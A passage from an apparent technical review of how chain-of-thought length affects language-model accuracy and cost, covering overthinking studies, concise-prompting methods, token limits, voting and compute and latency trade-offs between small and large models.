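Accuracy rises and then falls in both columns. The weaker model does best with about eight steps and the stronger one with about four. In general, the best number of steps is:

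N* = (T/M) × Z/(Z + 1)

Here Z is the number below −1 for which Z × e^Z = −(1 − T/C)/e. Since Z doesn't depend on M, doubling a model's ability halves its best number of steps. The best number of steps rises with the number of additions in a problem, but more slowly. When T is small compared with C, a problem with four times as many additions is best solved in roughly twice as many steps, so each step should do roughly twice as many additions.

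The formula leaves out checking and self-correction, which make up much of long chains, and it assumes that errors grow in direct proportion to the work. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) argues against such specific assumptions about error, but its different theory also predicts that the best length falls as models become larger and more capable.

### Testing the best length

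Wu and colleagues trained small transformers to add and controlled how many additions the models did in each step, so the length of the chain didn't depend on how well an attempt was going. On problems with 24 additions, accuracy was 96% with 5 steps, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24. The best number of steps was lower for models with more layers and higher for longer sums. This is good evidence that extra steps can cause errors, though the experiment covered only tiny models doing one task.

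They also had four Qwen 2.5 models solve problems from the hardest level of MATH, the competition set from which MATH-500 comes. Each model wrote 60 solutions of varied length to each of 30 problems. The length with the highest accuracy averaged about 14 steps for the model with 1.5 billion parameters and 4 steps for the model with 72 billion. The smallest model's best length also rose with problem difficulty (a correlation of 0.57 across 100 problems). *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) also found that the best length was longer on harder maths for Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

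The result for model size is weaker than it looks because each model was tested on only 30 problems, so the length that scored best will have done so partly by chance. Wu and colleagues also counted steps rather than tokens. A large model might fit more into each step, so if it takes 4 steps where a small model takes 14, the percentage reduction in tokens might be much smaller than the percentage reduction in steps.

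Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025), in *Critical Thinking*, looked for a best reply length in 15 models, the largest with 685 billion parameters, on ten tasks with exact rules. They gave no instructions about length and grouped the replies by length. For every pairing of model and task, accuracy peaked at some length, which they call the critical length. A peak alone is weak evidence of a best length, because one group of replies will always score highest in noisy data.

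In a more informative test, they varied the number of steps a puzzle required and the number of possible states. In a puzzle about shuffled objects, for instance, they could add more swaps or more objects. The critical length rose with the number of steps (an average correlation of 0.80) but was only weakly related to the number of states (0.23). This would make sense if the model uses the text to track where the objects are, because each new swap needs another line, while an extra object doesn't make the lines any longer. Discarding replies far from the predicted length raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 32B by 3.7 points but didn't change that of Llama 3.1 8B.

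### Long chains also mark hard questions

Most comparisons of long and short replies confound length with question difficulty. Suppose a model writes about 200 tokens on an easy question and is right 95% of the time, and writes about 2,000 on a hard one and is right 40% of the time. Pooling these replies makes accuracy appear to fall sharply with length, even if every extra token helped on both questions.

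Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, had two reasoning models with 1.5 billion parameters answer each question ten times. On MATH, one of them averaged 2,907 tokens when it was right and 6,521 when it was wrong. Replies were shortest on questions the models always got right and longest on questions they always got wrong. Lee, Che and Peng found that GPT-4o also wrote more on questions it couldn't answer directly, even when the prompt set a fixed limit.

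Zhai and colleagues' analysis of MATH-500 shows how hard it is to interpret data on length and accuracy. They took 450 replies from each model, three for each of 150 problems, and divided them into ten equal groups by length.

| Group | DeepSeek-R1, average words | DeepSeek-R1, accuracy | Qwen3-30B-Thinking, average words | Qwen3-30B-Thinking, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest tenth | 141 | 80.0% | 483 | 93.3% |
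| 2nd | 192 | 91.1% | 652 | 100.0% |
| 3rd | 246 | 93.3% | 1,013 | 88.9% |
| 5th | 403 | 84.4% | 2,043 | 75.6% |
| 7th | 758 | 84.4% | 2,901 | 71.1% |
| 9th | 2,580 | 62.2% | 4,961 | 68.9% |
| Longest tenth | 4,525 | 44.4% | 8,898 | 84.4% |

DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from a peak of 93.3% to 44.4%. Qwen3's dropped from 100% to 68.9% and then recovered, so Zhai and colleagues' description of it as essentially flat is fair only if one compares the first and last groups. Each group has only 45 replies, so a single figure can easily be off by ten percentage points.

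Zhai and colleagues suggest that an unusually long reply from DeepSeek-R1 is a sign that the problem is hard for it, while Qwen3 produces long replies either way. That is plausible, but the length limit of 8,192 tokens per reply may also have contributed. Mathematical text usually takes well over one token per word, so some of R1's longest replies were probably cut off before reaching an answer. Qwen3's longest replies averaged 8,898 words, more than would normally fit under the limit, so the limit evidently didn't restrict them in the same way.

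### Comparing replies to the same question

Comparing several replies to the same question removes the effect of the question's difficulty. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) generated 20 replies to every question with four reasoning models, then scored the shortest, the longest and a random one. The table gives averages over three sets of 30 competition maths problems.

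| Model | Tokens, shortest | Tokens, longest | Accuracy, shortest | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 5,791 | 19,233 | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ 32B | 10,109 | 21,867 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| Nemotron Super 49B | 7,083 | 19,098 | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (670B) | 12,750 | 24,615 | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

The shortest reply was 14 to 35 percentage points more accurate than the longest. Hassid and colleagues excluded replies that hit the length limit, so those can't explain the gap. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the longest replies were again the least accurate, but the shortest were at most 4 points more accurate than randomly chosen ones.

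The shortest reply isn't always the most accurate. In Su and colleagues' tests, one model was most accurate with its second-shortest reply on MATH and its fourth-shortest on GSM8K, and beyond those points accuracy fell as replies got longer. *SEER* (2025) reports that on one programming problem, a 7-billion-parameter model's failed attempts had a median length of 9,489 tokens, compared with 8,296 for its successful ones.

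Even these comparisons don't prove that longer reasoning causes wrong answers. After a mistake, a model often backtracks and tries another approach, which lengthens the reply, and the mistake also makes a wrong answer more likely. Hassid and colleagues found fewer such reversals in shorter chains. If the mistake is the cause, telling the model to be brief won't prevent it. Wang and Reid found that length made almost no difference among replies with the same plan, which also suggests that length isn't the cause.

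### Experiments that change the length

*The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of length directly by adding steps to the exemplars that restate the question, summarise progress or check the answer. With hand-written exemplars, the added steps raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on seven of eight benchmarks, including from 64.7% to 70.1% on GSM8K. Accuracy fell by about 3 points on the eighth, a set of easy one-equation problems. Shortening the exemplars by merging sentences, without removing information, lowered accuracy to roughly its level without exemplars.

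Jin and colleagues picked the best number of added steps separately for each benchmark, which will have made the results look better. Their finding is still compatible with accuracy peaking at some chain length, if GPT-3.5 Turbo's ordinary chains were shorter than that. They also compared three OpenAI models on GSM8K. The weakest gained the most from added steps, and GPT-4 could be given the most without losing accuracy. That doesn't show that GPT-4 needs the extra steps, so the comparison neither contradicts nor supports Wu and colleagues.

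*Brief Is Better* (2026) shows that longer reasoning can quickly become harmful on a short task. Qwen 2.5 7B had to choose a software function and fill in its inputs. It scored 40.5% with no reasoning, 82.5% with up to 32 tokens of reasoning, 36.0% with up to 128 and 18.0% with a much higher limit. A 1.5-billion-parameter version peaked lower, at 64.0%, but lost only 12.5 points between 32 and 128 tokens. The paper's tentative explanation is that the larger model's longer chains are more self-consistent, so when a chain goes wrong, the final answer follows it.

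Zhai and colleagues took correct solutions by four reasoning models, cut them off after each step in turn and made the model answer immediately. On average, between 61% and 93% of the steps came after the point where the model could first give the right answer. In one case DeepSeek-R1 needed only the first of its 86 steps, and used the rest to rederive the result and consider whether "log" meant the natural logarithm. When GPT-4o mini had to answer from the same partial solutions, the share of steps after that point fell to between 31% and 60%. The reasoning models needed a much larger share of their steps on the hardest problems.

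Very long chains can improve scores on programming olympiad problems. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) tested models on these problems with increasing limits on reply length. Two gpt-oss models and DeepSeek-R1 kept scoring higher up to the longest replies each could write, while Qwen3 235B stopped improving at about 48,000 tokens.

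## Getting the accuracy with fewer tokens

Users can often shorten a chain of thought by half or more, and lose only a few points of accuracy, by asking for short steps, preferably with exemplars that show them. The loss tends to be larger on hard problems and in models with about 3 billion parameters or fewer. A strict output limit is riskier because it can cut off the chain before the model reaches an answer. With the same amount of compute, a small model that writes out its steps can beat a much larger one that answers directly, at least on school maths.

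### Three ways to ask for less

The replies below show the kind of answer each instruction is meant to produce for this problem: Jason has 20 lollipops, gives some to Denny and has 12 left. How many did he give away?

| Style | Instruction | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Give only the answer | 8 |
| Ordinary chain of thought | Think step by step | Jason started with 20 lollipops. He now has 12. To find how many he gave to Denny, subtract what is left from what he had: 20 − 12 = 8. |
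| Concise chain of thought | Think step by step and be concise | Jason had 20 and has 12 left. 20 − 12 = 8. |
| Chain of Draft | Use at most five words per step | 20 − x = 12; x = 20 − 12 = 8 |
| Token budget | Think step by step in under 50 tokens | He had 20 and has 12, so he gave away 20 − 12 = 8. |

The problem, the direct answer and the draft come from Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Draft*. The other replies are illustrations.

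Renze and Guven (2024) tested the concise style in *The Benefits of a Concise Chain of Thought on Problem-Solving* by adding "Be concise" to an ordinary prompt and cutting the worked solution in its one example to two sentences. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions from ten benchmarks, GPT-3.5's replies became 48% shorter and GPT-4's 50% shorter, with no significant change in either model's overall accuracy. On two sets of maths questions, however, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 27.69% (probably a relative change, like the figures for length), while the stronger GPT-4 showed no significant loss.

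The total cost fell by much less than the output length. GPT-4's output cost halved, from $10.53 to $5.29, but its total cost fell only 23%, from $26.90 to $20.58, because most of the money went to processing the prompts.

Telling a model to be concise shortens its replies less when the prompt has no exemplar. *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a test of "Be concise" on GSM8K with five models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The models kept 99.9% of their accuracy on average, but their replies were only 11.5% shorter.

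### Chain of Draft in large and small models

Xu and colleagues wrote their exemplars in draft style and told the models to keep each step to five words, without enforcing it. These are their results on GSM8K:

| Model | Direct answers | Full chain | Draft | Tokens, full chain | Tokens, draft | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 95.4% | 91.1% | 205 | 44 | 90% |
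| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 95.8% | 91.4% | 190 | 40 | 86% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.9% | 70.7% | 52.5% | 195 | 98 | 73% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 7.2% | 59.1% | 43.1% | 236 | 41 | 69% |
| Zoom 2.3B | 5.9% | 77.7% | 50.9% | 129 | 56 | 63% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 5.7% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 141 | 75 | 69% |

The two commercial models, GPT-4o and Claude, each lost a little over 4 points of accuracy when they wrote drafts instead of full chains, and the four small models lost 8 to 27. The words that drafts leave out therefore help small models more. With full chains, GPT-4o used about 3,700 extra tokens per additional correct answer and Claude about 3,400, while the small models used between 270 and 1,220.

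Xu and colleagues suspect that models have seen few drafts of this kind in training, and their test without exemplars fits that explanation. Claude's accuracy with drafts fell to 65.5%, barely above the 61.9% it scored with direct answers, while full chains still reached 90.4%. GPT-4o held up better with drafts, at 84.4%. These results are a reason to write exemplars when using this method.

The paper's main claim is that drafts can match the accuracy of full chains with as little as 7.6% of the tokens. That figure comes from one favourable case, Claude on Sports Understanding, where replies shrank from 189 tokens to 14 and accuracy rose from 93.2% to 97.3%. Judging whether a sentence about an athlete is plausible takes few steps, so most of the 189 tokens were presumably unnecessary.

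### Stated token budgets

Another approach is to put a number in the prompt, as in "Let's think step by step and use less than 50 tokens". *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows why the number matters. In its example, Peyton has a one-hour yoga class, a cooking class nine times as long, a half-hour cheese tasting, a museum tour half as long as the cooking class and two hours of errands, for a total of 17 hours.

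| Instruction to GPT-4o mini | Tokens written | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 15 | 12.5 (wrong) |
| Think step by step | 258 | 17 |
| The same, in under 50 tokens | 86 | 17 |
| The same, in under 10 tokens | 157 | 17 |

The model exceeded both budgets, and its reply was longer under the impossibly small one. Han and colleagues saw the same effect on other questions, and think that a model stops limiting its output when the budget is too tight.

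The best budget differs from question to question, and finding it by trial and error requires knowing the right answer. In their practical version, the model first estimates how many tokens a question needs and then receives its own estimate as the budget. Across six sets of maths questions, this cut GPT-4o mini's average output from 461 tokens to 149 and its accuracy from 83.8% to 81.0%. The average hides a wide spread. Accuracy rose by 3 points on GSM8K and fell by 8 on college maths, where other models lost less:

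| Model, on college maths | Full chain | With a budget | Tokens, full chain | Tokens, with a budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 78.0% | 70.0% | 676 | 260 |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 80.0% | 602 | 182 |
| Yi-lightning | 79.3% | 76.7% | 998 | 374 |
| o3-mini | 97.3% | 96.7% | 1,164 | 678 |

Han and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o mini lost the most because it has fewer parameters. That agrees with the results for drafts, though the developers haven't published these models' sizes. The estimate also requires a separate call to the model. Yi-lightning's output fell by 63%, but its cost per question fell by only 20%.

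### Newer models and harder problems

The models in those tests are old, and many of the questions were easy for them. In *Thinking with Reasoning Skills*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested drafts and token budgets on harder maths with newer models. They sorted the problems by how long each model's reasoning was when it wasn't asked to be brief. On problems where GPT-OSS-120B had written more than 10,000 tokens, both methods scored below the ordinary prompt. Drafts also reduced accuracy on the harder problems for several other models, including Gemini 3 Pro.

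Zhao and colleagues promoted a rival method that adds short notes from previously solved problems to the prompt. It cut the output of one of ByteDance's Doubao models from 3,453 tokens to 1,411, with accuracy almost unchanged at about 95%. But their default prompt for Doubao also set a token budget, so the notes may not account for the whole reduction. In a separate test on a later Doubao model, adding notes left the average length at 2,240 tokens.

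Reasoning models also differ in how much they shorten their reasoning when asked to be brief. *SEER* reports that an instruction to be brief cut gpt-oss-20b's chains from 481 tokens to 238 on a set of programming problems, while accuracy rose. Most of the other models shortened their chains much less. One possible reason is that gpt-oss-20b has a built-in control for reasoning length.

Training can reduce token use while roughly preserving accuracy, even when prompting doesn't. *Concise-9B* (2026) describes a method that trains a model on its own short, correct solutions. After this training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model used 43% fewer tokens, and its accuracy stayed within about a point of the original. The same method saved only 1% to 4% of tokens on Olmo-3-7B-Think, whose chains were already about half as long as Qwen's.

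### Spending tokens only where a question needs them

A fixed instruction shortens the chains for easy and hard questions alike. On MATH-500, GPT-4o averaged 635 tokens with an ordinary prompt and 505 when told to be concise. Lee, Che and Peng estimate that it could have reached the same accuracy with an average of 172 if it had used only the minimum each question needed. Nobody knows those minimums in advance, so 172 is a theoretical lower bound, but it suggests that most of the waste comes from treating every question the same way.

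One way to save tokens is to try answering without long reasoning first. In *DART* (2026), Qwen3 8B drafts answers with its thinking mode off and thinks at length only when the drafts disagree. On MATH-500, this used 3,475 tokens per question, compared with 5,382 for the method it was tested against, and was 2.6 points more accurate. The average wait fell from 67.6 seconds to 29.5.

Another approach is to stop a chain when further reasoning seems pointless. *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2026) describes software that interrupts the model after each step, prompts it for an answer and records the probability the model gives that answer. The software ends the chain if the probability is high, or if it has stayed low or unstable for too long. The second condition matters because failed attempts use many tokens. On AIME problems,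 Qwen3 4B averaged about 12,000 tokens when it was right and more than 25,000 when it was wrong. The method cut total token use by 25% to 50%, counting the tokens used by the interruptions. It needs access to the model's probabilities and its unfinished chain, so it won't work with services that hide either.

### Does brevity make large models more accurate?

Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, reports something more surprising than a cheap saving. Hakim ran 31 models on 1,485 questions from five benchmarks and found 115 questions on which models with at least 70 billion parameters did worse than models with at most 10 billion. Three small models and four bigger ones then answered those 115 questions again under three prompts:

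| Prompt | Small models | Bigger models | Median tokens, bigger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.4% | 40.2% | 197 |
| Brief | 81.3% | 66.5% | 78 |
| Answer only | 69.5% | 61.7% | 57 |

The brief prompt raised the bigger models' accuracy by 26.3 points. Hakim concludes that large models talk themselves out of correct answers.

The choice of questions inflates this result. Suppose a model gets 80% of questions right with either of two prompts, but its failures with one are unrelated to its failures with the other. If we keep only the questions it failed with the first prompt, it scores 0% with that prompt and 80% with the second, though neither prompt is better. Real failures overlap, so the distortion is smaller, but it always favours the new prompt. Greedy decoding makes it worse, because repeating the ordinary prompt mostly reproduces the old failures. The small models had the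 opposite problem because Hakim had picked questions they tended to get right, so their accuracy could fall further than it could rise.

The prompts also differed in the answer format they requested. On the multiple-choice questions, which made up 68 of the 115, only the brief prompt asked for a letter, and the software marked a reply wrong if it found no letter. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the bigger models trailed the smaller ones by 71.4 points with the ordinary prompt, so they can't have scored above 28.6%. That is close to guessing, on questions that much smaller models answer easily, and answers the software couldn't read seem a likelier cause than overlong reasoning.

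BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, supports this reading. Its ordinary prompt already asked for only "Yes" or "No", and the brief prompt didn't narrow the gap, which was 23.5 points with the ordinary prompt and 24.3 with the brief one. Hakim's own explanation is that elaboration is useful on BoolQ because the questions require combining several sentences. Hakim also checked 200 random replies and found that the software had read 98.5% of them correctly. But selecting the questions on which bigger models did badly would also select many of the replies that the software misread.

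Hakim calls the narrowing of the gap an upper bound, because the four bigger models had trailed by more than their group as a whole. Two of the four, with 32 and 67 billion parameters, fall below the study's threshold of 70 billion. The claim that brevity puts bigger models ahead on maths and science is based on 13 questions from GSM8K and 11 from MMLU.

Even at face value, a gain of 26.3 points on 115 questions is only 2 points across all 1,485 if the brief prompt changes nothing on the rest, and it might well lower accuracy there. A fair test would run both prompts on every question, or use one set of runs to choose the questions and then measure the effect on different models or new questions. Both prompts would ask for the answer in the same format. A third prompt that rewords the ordinary one without mentioning length would show how much any change of wording helps.

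### When a hard limit cuts the chain

Unlike a token budget in the prompt, which the model can exceed, a hard output limit is a software setting that stops the model after a fixed number of tokens, whether or not it has finished. This can lower a reasoning model's accuracy. In *The Coupling Tax*, Qwen3 8B with a 512-token limit scored 56.9% on GSM8K with its thinking mode on and 93.1% with it off.

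Turning the thinking mode off didn't produce direct answers. The model still wrote 152 tokens on average, about the length of an ordinary chain of thought. The comparison is therefore between a short chain that fits under the limit and a long one that often doesn't. In thinking mode, only 37.4% of the replies finished in time, and 99.0% of those were correct. When the limit cut a reply off, the software took the best number it could find in the unfinished text, which was right 31.8% of the time. Together these give the score:

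0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 56.9%

The 99.0% is partly a matter of which questions finish first, since easy ones need shorter chains. If both rates stayed the same as the limit rose, thinking mode would catch up once 91% of the chains could finish:

(93.1 − 31.8) ÷ (99.0 − 31.8) = 0.91

Thinking mode caught up in accuracy at a limit of 2,048 tokens, where it wrote 744 tokens per question, compared with 153 for the other mode. On the harder MATH-500, it was still behind at that limit, with 54.8% accuracy against 68.4%.

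In thinking mode with 512 tokens, Qwen3.5 27B scored 18.4%, slightly better than Qwen3.5 9B at 15.5%. The paper cites the 27B score as evidence that the problem gets worse with model size, but the big drop is between the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 generations.

Models also differ in how well they answer from an unfinished chain. *Broken Chains* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2, held to half its token budget, scored 17% with a cut-off chain and 53% with no reasoning. A Grok model kept 80% to 90% accuracy with 30% of its budget.

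The simplest remedy is a higher limit. Another is to reserve tokens for the answer. If the chain hits its limit, the model runs again with thinking turned off and answers from the unfinished chain. *The Coupling Tax* tested a version of this, which scored 74.0% on MATH-500, compared with 71.0% for ordinary thinking with a 4,096-token limit. That version also tried each question with thinking off first, which may account for some of the improvement.

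A token limit can mislead researchers as well as users. *Forget Faster, Think Shorter* (2026) points out that a score under a fixed limit mixes how long a model reasons with whether it finishes. Reporting the share of finished replies alongside accuracy separates the two.

### Voting over several chains

Extra tokens can also go into more chains instead of longer ones. In voting, or self-consistency, the model answers the same question several times with some randomness, and the most common answer is chosen. If each chain has a 70% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question and the errors are independent, the majority of three chains is right 78.4% of the time, a gain of 8.4 percentage points for triple the output. Real errors are not independent, and voting can't help if the model misreads a question the same way every time.

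*Incorporating Token Usage into Prompting Strategy Evaluation* (Sypherd, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) measured how many extra tokens each percentage point of accuracy took, using models of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters on GSM8K, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. Moving from the bare question to few-shot chain-of-thought prompting took about 65 extra tokens per question for each point gained. Moving from there to a vote over ten chains took about 6,700 per question for each point, or 670,000 tokens per additional correct answer.

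These figures count the exemplars as well as the output. They are also averages of ratios, so a few cases where voting barely helped can raise them a lot. The difference is still large enough to make voting a poor default, and Sypherd and colleagues suggest using it only when accuracy matters far more than cost.

Weighting the votes can reduce the number of tokens needed. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) reports that its weighted vote matched the accuracy of an ordinary vote with up to 21 times fewer tokens, though that was the best case among several models and benchmarks.

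### A small model with steps or a large one without

A user could also spend the extra computation on a larger model and ask it for a direct answer. To compare the two options, count operations. A model does about two per parameter for each token it reads or writes:

Operations ≈ 2 × parameters × (prompt tokens + output tokens)

*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) uses the same rate per token to compare models at equal cost. Take a prompt of 100 tokens and a model with 70 billion parameters that answers in 5. It does 2 × 70 billion × 105 operations, or about 1.47 × 10¹³. A model with 8 billion parameters matches that when it writes T tokens, where:

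T = (70 ÷ 8) × 105 − 100 ≈ 820

The small model can therefore write about 820 tokens before it uses more computation than the large one. With a 1,000-token prompt, the figure rises to about 7,800, because the large model uses much more computation to read the prompt. For a model that uses only some of its parameters per token, the comparison should count only the active ones. The 8-billion-parameter model could write about 440 tokens after the 100-token prompt before using more computation than Mistral Large 3, which has 41 billion active parameters.

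On school maths, a small model using chain-of-thought should beat a 70-billion-parameter model's direct answers on accuracy while using less computation. Llama 3.1 8B scores 85% on GSM8K with about 179 tokens. With a 100-token prompt, that takes 30% of the computation the 70-billion-parameter model uses to answer directly. The larger model is unlikely to reach 85% with direct answers, since GPT-4o scored 53.3% that way on the same benchmark in Xu and colleagues' tests.

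The result would probably reverse on questions of fact. Written steps add little there, and a larger model usually knows more.

### Why latency and price can differ

The formula counts arithmetic, but that is often not what keeps a user waiting. A chip can process all the tokens of a prompt at once, but it has to produce output tokens one at a time. For each output token, it must fetch the model's parameters from memory again, and this and other fixed work take up much of the time.

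*Rethinking Model Efficiency* timed Qwen models that can read images on a single Nvidia H100 chip. The 8-billion-parameter model wrote 47 tokens a second and the 2-billion one 62, so four times as many parameters made it only about a quarter slower. The larger model needed 2.7 seconds for 128 tokens, while the smaller one needed 4.1 seconds for 256, despite doing about half as much arithmetic on the output. At 47 tokens a second, the break-even chain of 820 tokens would take more than 17 seconds. A five-token answer from a larger model would normally arrive much sooner. The difference can narrow on a busy server, which uses more of the chip's capacity for arithmetic by processing many users' requests together.

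The same cut in tokens doesn't always save the same amount of time. In Xu and colleagues' GSM8K tests, drafts cut output by 79% for both commercial models, but the wait fell from 4.2 seconds to 1.0 for GPT-4o and from 3.1 to 1.6 for Claude.

Price lists change the calculation again, because output tokens usually cost more than input tokens, five times as much for GPT-6 Astra. If the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models were priced in proportion to their size, with the same five-to-one ratio of output to input prices, the break-even point would fall from 820 tokens to about 200. Llama 3.1 8B, at 179 tokens, would then only just be cheaper. Actual prices also reflect competition and demand, so listed rates are a better guide than parameter counts for anyone paying by the token. A company that runs its own models has to consider memory too. At 16 bits per parameter, the larger model's weights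 take up about 140 gigabytes and the smaller model's take up 16.
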